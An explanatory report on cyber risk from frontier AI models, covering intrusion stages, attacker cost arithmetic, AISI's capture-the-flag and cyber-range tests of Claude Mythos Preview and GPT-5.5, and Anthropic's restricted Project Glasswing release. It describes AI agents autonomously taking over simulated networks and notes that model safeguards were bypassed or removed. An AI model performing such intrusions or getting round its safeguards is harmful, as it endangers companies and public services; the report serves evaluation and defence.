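# Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models and how AI safety institutes assess them

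## Background: how an attack works and who tests the models

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system, disrupt it or steal from it. Skilled people used to do nearly all of the difficult work, but frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now do much of it. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all read and write code fluently, and in government tests the strongest models have taken over simulated company networks without human help. Attackers have also begun to use AI against real firms and public services.

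Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release. The two most important for cybersecurity are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a US centre at the standards agency NIST. Neither defends networks; firms do that themselves, with advice from security agencies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Judging what a test result means for a hospital or a factory requires knowing how an intrusion unfolds.

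### From reconnaissance to objective

A fictional maker of machine parts has 300 employees, an online ordering page, a payroll system and a shared store of design files. An intruder who wants to hold the company to ransom starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of its computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. Much of this information is public, so the company may not notice anything.

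Next the intruder needs initial access, a foothold on one machine. Four routes accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations, according to *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, ITPro's article on the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Attackers exploited a public-facing application, misused a valid account, exploited a remote service (such as the gateway staff use to log in from home), or sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

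A foothold is often of little use alone. The machine might belong to a sales clerk who can read only email and order forms. So the intruder looks for credentials: passwords, keys and the login tokens that computers store so people don't have to keep signing in. With stolen credentials, the intruder can pose as someone else, and the login looks ordinary in the company's records.

Intruders still cannot do much damage with the clerk's account, so they seek wider privileges. An administrator can install software, create accounts and switch off protection. An intruder gets those rights by stealing an administrator's credentials, or by using a flaw or careless setting that gives an ordinary account more power than the company intended.

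The intruder then moves from one machine to the next, because a careful company divides its network so that a clerk's computer cannot reach the design files directly. The intruder often repeats the search for credentials and privileges on each machine until the objective is within reach. In this example, the objective is to copy the designs, scramble the payroll data and demand money. In a power plant, it might be to interfere with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

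Security specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain, because the attacker has to complete its stages to reach the goal. AISI describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps across many machines, which take human experts hours, days or weeks. Over a chain that long, a modest gain in a model's reliability at each step can produce a large jump in completed attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the attacker gets one try at each. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and real intruders can retry a failed step or find a way round it.

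Tests of single skills can therefore overstate or understate the risk. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) criticised existing tests as ad hoc. They proposed examining the whole attack chain, partly to show defenders where targeted measures would help. For example, a company that misses a phishing email may still detect the suspicious login that follows.

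### Flaws, agents and safeguards

Several stages of an intrusion depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, a correction that each customer then has to install. Attackers can use the flaw until the customer installs the patch, which can take a long time. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped the government cut its own repair time from 50 days to eight, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. There is no patch for a flaw the maker does not know about. If the flaw is a careless setting, the owner has to find and change it.

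A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and has it carry out a task over many steps. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. The cycle repeats until the agent completes the task, ends the attempt early or uses up its token budget. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, which limits how much work the agent can do and what the attempt costs.

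Test results depend heavily on the token budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised success rates on its cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. A tester who stops early will therefore underrate a model, but gaining the last few points on a hard task is expensive. Costs have been low so far, with AISI's average run costing around $10 at a limit of 50 million tokens.

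Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and limiting access. These safeguards vary in quality. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. It also says that, for certain malicious requests, bypassing the safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier.

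Such safeguards hold only while the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A determined user can then remove the safeguards entirely. The NCSC and AISI warned of this in a joint post in March 2026, according to the unsigned wiki summary *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*.

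### How AI raises the risk

The most familiar worry is that AI helps less skilled attackers. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes a precedent in "script kiddies", people with little understanding of computers who ran hacking tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. An AI agent goes further than a ready-made tool because it can adapt when something fails, and a person could give it tasks they lack the experience to do themselves. In 2023 the models that AISI tested were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a task typically requiring more than ten years of experience.

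It is less certain how far this carries over to real networks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans in offensive operations. They argued that assessments now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because the agents have become too capable for simpler settings. The intelligence agency GCHQ was more cautious in an interview published by the British computing society BCS. It said that more people can try to attack, but that human capability still matters and AI makes attackers faster without necessarily making them smarter.

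Speed is a separate danger, because automation makes attacks cheap and numerous. Ben Dewar-Powell, AISI's chief information security officer, named it as the main cyber concern in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. He expected agents to automate the entire kill chain, so that campaigns that once took weeks could take hours and run in parallel. This may benefit attackers who already had the skills but lacked the time.

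O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports an example that the NCSC described in November 2026. Attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a model run penetration-testing tools by itself, against organisations' internet-facing systems. The attacks took some services offline and compromised some systems. None of the vulnerabilities was new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. This is close to the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques.

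AI can also find unknown vulnerabilities, which threaten even a company that installs every patch on the day of release. The UK government's cyber coordination centre ran a series of internal hackathons in which staff used frontier models to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Those flaws now have patches, but an attacker running the same search earlier could have found and exploited them.

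Finding flaws helps a defender only if somebody repairs them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said at an event covered by The Independent that the most under-appreciated threat was AI revealing the true extent of the country's vulnerability faster than anyone could sort through it and respond. He expected defenders to end up far better off, after a painful period for firms that cannot use AI to defend themselves.

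### The attacker's arithmetic

Most criminals who break into companies do so for money, and they choose targets accordingly. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* the gain if it does and *C* the cost of trying. On average an attempt pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*, or equally *G* > *C* / *p*.

*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* reports that the NCSC and AISI, in a joint post, put the cost *C* of one full attempt by an AI agent on a simulated company network at about £65. If 1% of attempts on real firms succeeded, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain would have to exceed £65 / 0.01, or £6,500. If an attempt by hired specialists cost £10,000, also an illustrative figure, and had the same 1% chance of success, the gain would have to exceed £1 million.

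Many small firms that could not pay an extortionist £1 million could pay £6,500. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for what has protected such firms. It gives the example of a software firm of 50 people, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion even if its defences are poor, because the experts have richer targets. That protection weakens once expertise costs £65 a time. The UK minister Liz Kendall made the same point in an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*: "Attackers go where defences are weakest."

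The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because good specialists would succeed more than 1% of the time. At a 20% success rate, their threshold would fall to £50,000, still nearly eight times the agent's. However, the £10,000 that pays for one specialist attempt would pay for 153 automated ones. If each of those has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%.

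The £65 covers one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In March 2026, the best model completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps in that simulation, and no publicly available model had completed them all. The figure also leaves out what a criminal spends on choosing targets, hiding and collecting the money. If those costs came to £500 per attempt, the threshold at a 1% chance of success would rise from £6,500 to £56,500, which is still far below £1 million.

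In later tests, success rates changed more than costs. In December 2026 AISI reported results from a better-defended test network, where one model succeeded in every completed run at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the model's safeguards and no human defenders were watching, so the success rate is not an estimate of how often the model would succeed against a real company.

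The way *p* grows with the token budget gives attackers a further reason to spread their money across many targets. If each doubling of effort against one target adds a fixed amount to *p*, as in AISI's tests, then *p* eventually exceeds that amount, and an attacker does better by trying twice as many companies. Defenders can use the same formula. A firm that cuts an intruder's chances from 1% to 0.1% raises the gain needed to break even from £6,500 to £65,000, which may be enough to make it a poor target. The reasoning fits criminals best, because a hostile state that wants to disrupt a power grid does not measure its gain in pounds.

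### The testing institutes

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, and its staff have tested frontier models since November of that year. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that its work did not cover bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute was to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

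AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's science and technology department. According to its *About* page, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Leading developers give it access to models before release. Its cyber tests include capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole attack. The UK government says developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

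The Biden administration created the US body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* called the change recent. This report uses the older short name, CAISI, for all periods.

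The US centre's tasks have changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and gives its tasks as writing guidelines and making voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the administration, which had until then opposed intervening in AI development, announced that the government would evaluate new models before release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) reports that the decision was apparently triggered by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was skilled at finding vulnerabilities. The centre is small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting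 to the White House.

AISI and CAISI can measure what a model does and tell its developer and the government, but they do not license models. Neither can keep a model off the market until its developer proves it safe, as a medicines regulator can with a drug. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, announced none and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A year later, after Narayan promised stronger protection, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, still saw "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

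Security agencies do a different job from AISI. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, is the UK's national technical authority for cyber security and works daily with organisations that are under attack or at risk of it. ITPro reported that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 of them, 80 of which it judged nationally significant. Its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins. AISI studies models, mostly in artificial settings, so a firm under attack would have no reason to call it.

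AISI shares its findings on offensive capabilities with the NCSC and other security organisations, according to another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026). The NCSC can then turn these findings into advice. A joint post by AISI and the NCSC in March 2026 was an early product of this arrangement. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced the post as the defensive counterpart to AISI's research on attacks, covering how organisations could use AI to harden their systems, detect intruders and respond to them.

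## The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

A few weeks after that post, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

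AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and the network had no defenders. These conditions affect what the result means for a real company.

### Puzzles and ranges

AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, and moved to harder tests as the models improved. Most of its measurements now come from capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Scoring is simple because the agent either retrieves the flag or fails to.

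By the end of April 2026, the suite had 95 tasks in four tiers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI calls the tiers technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It built the advanced tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. Some require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Others require the agent to exploit errors in how a program handles memory, break weak cryptography or unpack disguised malware. In the April test, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two lower tiers and up to 50 million in the two upper tiers, and averaged the results of five runs.

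A model can do well on such puzzles and still be poor at breaking into systems. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle code generation or network analysis well as separate tasks, but fail when they have to combine such tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found the same weakness in models available up to January 2026. Those models quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty puzzles but consistently failed the ones that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all.

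AISI built its cyber ranges to test the missing ability. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, separate sections with restricted traffic between them. The agent can reach the network but has no passwords. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. Because AISI counts the steps an agent completes, it can also compare models that never reach the end.

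"Cooling Tower" is a shorter, seven-step range that ends in operational technology, an industrial control system. The agent first has to get through ordinary office-style computers, and this affects how to interpret the results.

### The results in April and May

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

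Results varied widely around the average. The three complete runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 each, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. In most attempts, Mythos Preview got stuck at roughly the same steps as its predecessor, but when it got past them, it could complete the rest.

Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since the test had given it little chance to try.

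On 30 April AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. On expert puzzles it scored 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes these scores to AISI's "advanced suite".

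Mythos Preview thus has two scores for expert tasks, 73% from the earlier post and 68.6% from the shared comparison. Only the 68.6% can be compared with GPT-5.5's 71.4%. It puts Mythos Preview slightly behind, by less than the margin of error, whereas the 73% would put it ahead. AISI's task sets also vary in its other work, with 71 capture-the-flag tasks in one research paper and 78 in a later analysis.

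In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both ranges. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in April.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert puzzles, AISI's first Mythos post | 73% | not included |
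| Expert puzzles, advanced suite, 30 April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, April | unsolved | unsolved |
| Cooling Tower, May | 3 of 10 (newer version) | unsolved |

The research group Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, and attributes the stronger results to the partners' version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some of the first comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the early version. AISI's April figures therefore came from a weaker model than the one partners were already using.

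Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. The increase from 3 to 6 successes is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer version was better. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never done, and this strengthens the case.

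A real improvement could be small at each step. Under the simplified model used earlier, with 32 independent steps and one try at each, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks completed from 30% to 60%.

### Time horizons

A score of 73% depends on which puzzles are in the suite. To follow progress over several years, AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it at a stated success rate. In its May post, AISI used a success rate of 80% and estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI would therefore expect the model to succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

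AISI starts by assigning every puzzle a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes this as a penalised logistic fit. In its simplest form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *L* is

*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *L*)),

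where *a* reflects the model's general level and *b* how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The penalty discourages extreme values of the fitted numbers. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving gives the horizon:

ln *L* = (*a* − ln 4) / *b*.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. It published the estimate in December, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported. By February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

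If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of eight months gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and 4.7 months gives 2^2.55, or about 5.9. A model family that started at 16 minutes would reach about 45 minutes after a year on the slower trend and 94 minutes on the faster one. After two years, it would reach a little over two hours on the slower trend and about nine hours on the faster one. A firm that replaces its security equipment every few years would therefore be planning for much more capable attackers on the faster trend.

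AISI warns that the exponential curve is neither a forecast nor a law. But its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could no longer say by how much. AISI's longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

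To estimate *b*, AISI needs to see success fall as tasks get longer. When a model solves nearly every task, there is almost no fall to measure, so a horizon of 15 hours might fit the data about as well as one of several days. More long tasks would help, but human experts must spend a day or more on each. AISI did not use its ranges for this estimate because it had only two. In May, it left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

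### Why larger token budgets raise scores

If AISI had removed the cap for every model, success rates would have been too high for it to calculate horizons. The cap keeps models comparable but understates what they can do.

Wrong guesses use up tokens, so with a small budget the attempt may end while the agent is still exploring, and AISI records a failure even if the agent's approach was right. Small budgets affect long tasks most. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for work that takes weeks, although individual tasks vary widely.

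No model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each of the 20 hours the task would take an expert. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes and might have reported that models could not complete the task.

This also helps explain why each doubling of the budget adds a similar number of percentage points, since each increase lets the model complete some of the longer tasks. In AISI's joint work with Irregular, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A government that saw only the 5% figure might decide that the model needed no special safeguards.

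More tokens help only if the agent can use them. Earlier models lost track of what they had done, or failed to recover from errors, and soon stopped improving. AISI now gives agents a compaction tool, which condenses the history of a long attempt to fit within the amount of text a model can read at once. Hacking also suits long attempts because the agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether a password opens an account. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that far larger token budgets raised scores by only 0.3 points on a set of medical questions, where checking is harder.

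The same AISI study found that newer models solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently on tasks they can solve, and often need fewer tokens to do so. To exclude lucky guesses, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they hit the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

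In April, AISI had expected Mythos Preview to keep improving on The Last Ones beyond 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues tested the newer version and found that its average levelled off before that point, high but short of full completion. Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, probably because it reached the limit of its ability early in the attack. Giving the newer Mythos version more tokens in the same set-up would therefore probably not have raised its successes from six to ten.

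The token budget also affects the estimated rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, but this is a rough conversion because AISI calculated the 4.7 months over a longer period.

AISI also estimated that the larger budget raised the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. The lower figure seems low given that two models solved eight-hour tasks under the same cap, perhaps because it comes from a line fitted through several models. The higher figure exceeds the 12-hour limit of AISI's longest puzzle in May, so it is partly an extrapolation. The evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for either number.

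### From a range to a real network

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because of three features of the test.

The Last Ones starts the agent inside the target network, whereas a criminal attacking the machine-parts maker from the previous section would first have to get in. The agent's success rate on the test therefore applies only to intruders who are already inside.

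No security staff were watching the agent, and little could stop it automatically. Real companies often have software that blocks suspicious programs, and larger ones have staff who investigate alerts and can disconnect a machine. AISI also imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the only downside to scanning every machine or trying hundreds of passwords was the tokens the agent used.

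AISI had also planted a complete route to the goal in the network, whereas a real network may not contain one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI later built a better-defended range without a planted route. In December, AISI announced that newer models had solved that range, although it still had no human defenders.

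A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Let the chance of a successful attack be

*P*(entry) × *P*(finishing the attack, given entry) × *P*(nobody stops it).

This estimate uses the newer version's 60% as the middle term. If each of the 32 steps carries a 3% chance of an alarm that leads staff to shut the intruder out, the chance of avoiding this at every step is 0.97^32, or about 38%, which lowers the 60% to 23%. If only one attempt in ten gets into the network, the overall success rate is 2.3%. The 3% and the one in ten are invented, and better detection would make the result far lower. Still, 2.3% is more than twice the break-even success rate in the earlier example of an automated attack on a small firm.

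Some differences favour the attacker. A person can steer the agent when it gets stuck, and a large network may offer several routes where the range had one. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on the progress another had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly repairs its systems after an intrusion could give the next agent a similar head start.

The lack of defenders in The Last Ones also matters less for some firms than for others. A bank with a security team on duty all night differs greatly from The Last Ones, but a parts maker whose only IT technician has gone home for the night may differ much less. AISI's result is a fairly direct warning for such a firm, provided the attacker can get in.

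### An independent set of ranges

AISI keeps its ranges private, which prevents models from training on them but also keeps outsiders from repeating the tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open alternative built by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. The paper criticises earlier tests for starting from services already known to be vulnerable and for using small networks with fixed attack paths. It also objects that AISI designed The Last Ones as a measurement study, not as a benchmark others could use.

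The benchmark's eight simulated networks contain 156 machines, of which only 43 belong to an attack route. The rest are decoys, so the agent has to decide where to focus its effort. Some networks run antivirus software, and some have an AI agent that acts as a defender and reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. A separate part of the benchmark covers the stage that The Last Ones leaves out, in which the agent gets only the address of a web application and has to find a way to exploit the application.

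The Fudan team tested GPT-5.5, the model closest to Mythos Preview in AISI's results, but not Mythos Preview itself. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems they tried, solving 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With detailed hints about the weaknesses, it solved 46.3%. On The Last Ones, it completed around 22 of 32 steps, or 69%.

Part of that gap may come from how the tests were run rather than from decoys or defences. The team gave each agent 500 steps and two hours, while AISI allowed 100 million tokens for an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, and the two tests were scored differently. The comparison therefore can't show how much defences alone reduce a model's success, but it is good reason not to assume that a percentage from one simulated network would hold on another, let alone on a real one.

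The agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one network they took over a company wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the credentials they needed to enter the next system. They also repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. AISI did not penalise any of this in its ranges, but at a company, a competent security team could have noticed it and stopped the attack.

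Automatic defences alone were less effective. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. A firm that relies on such software and never reads its alerts would benefit much less from the agents' clumsiness.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5's ability to get in from outside on 15 web applications containing 110 flaws. It exploited 16.1% of the flaws, averaged over three attempts, and across those attempts it exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. It did worst on flaws deep in an application, finding 35% of those two clicks or inputs from the starting page and 11% of those six away. The 12 of 15 figure is more useful to a website's owner than the 16.1%, because an attacker doesn't need to find every flaw. It is not a rate of successful break-ins, though, because not every flaw gives an intruder a foothold.

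### Was Mythos exceptional?

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and its release led to no cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI answered in June that some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests that both models nearly completed, which cannot show a gap even if there is one.

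Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap. The index also includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, so it is not fully independent evidence. The clearest gain was in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model had become at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more to look for them.

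In Irregular's CyScenarioBench, as in AISI's ranges, a run counts as a success only if the agent completes the whole scenario. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These figures support AISI's finding that the model was unusually good at long attacks, although it failed most of its runs.

The security firm XBOW had ten experts test the model and was impressed mainly by how well it read source code. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's testing, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was weaker at tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. XBOW also found that an agent using GPT-5.5, given more time to work, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money.

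For defenders, that comparison matters more than which model was best. AISI attributed the new abilities to general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which every leading developer is pursuing, rather than to anything specific to Mythos. AISI published its GPT-5.5 results just over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI had already released that model in ChatGPT with safeguards. Defenders had expected a head start from the restricted release of Mythos, but Axios wrote that this lead was disappearing faster than expected.

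## Project Glasswing: limiting access while software is repaired

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair software. In April 2026 the company had no plans for a general release, and it gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

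According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The people who maintain the two programs have patched both flaws.

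The plan was to give defenders the model before attackers had anything as good. Defenders would use it to find flaws in their software, repair them and get the repairs installed. By the time attackers obtained similar tools, the worst flaws would be gone. A delay between finding a flaw and installing its repair weakens the plan, because attackers can still use the flaw in the meantime.

### Restricting the model or checking the user

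OpenAI opened its tools to far more people than Anthropic did. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Vetted users meet fewer refusals, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real-world harm. OpenAI also gave CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards.

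Identity checks help because a filter's only input is the request, and a technician testing a company's own server asks for much the same help as an intruder. As an illustration, if one in every 1,000 such requests came from a criminal, a filter that blocked 99% of criminal requests and 5% of legitimate ones would block about 51 requests per 1,000, about 50 of them from honest users. A developer might therefore relax the filter for people it has vetted.

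Each extra account adds risk because a criminal could steal it or obtain it by lying. Anthropic's short list reduced that risk but left most firms waiting for their suppliers to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic later widened access in two ways. In August it let business customers have their code scanned by a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that these customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly. In October, Anthropic brought its approach closer to OpenAI's by expanding its own vetting programme and moving Glasswing's members into it. The programme now has three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

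### What the partners found

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

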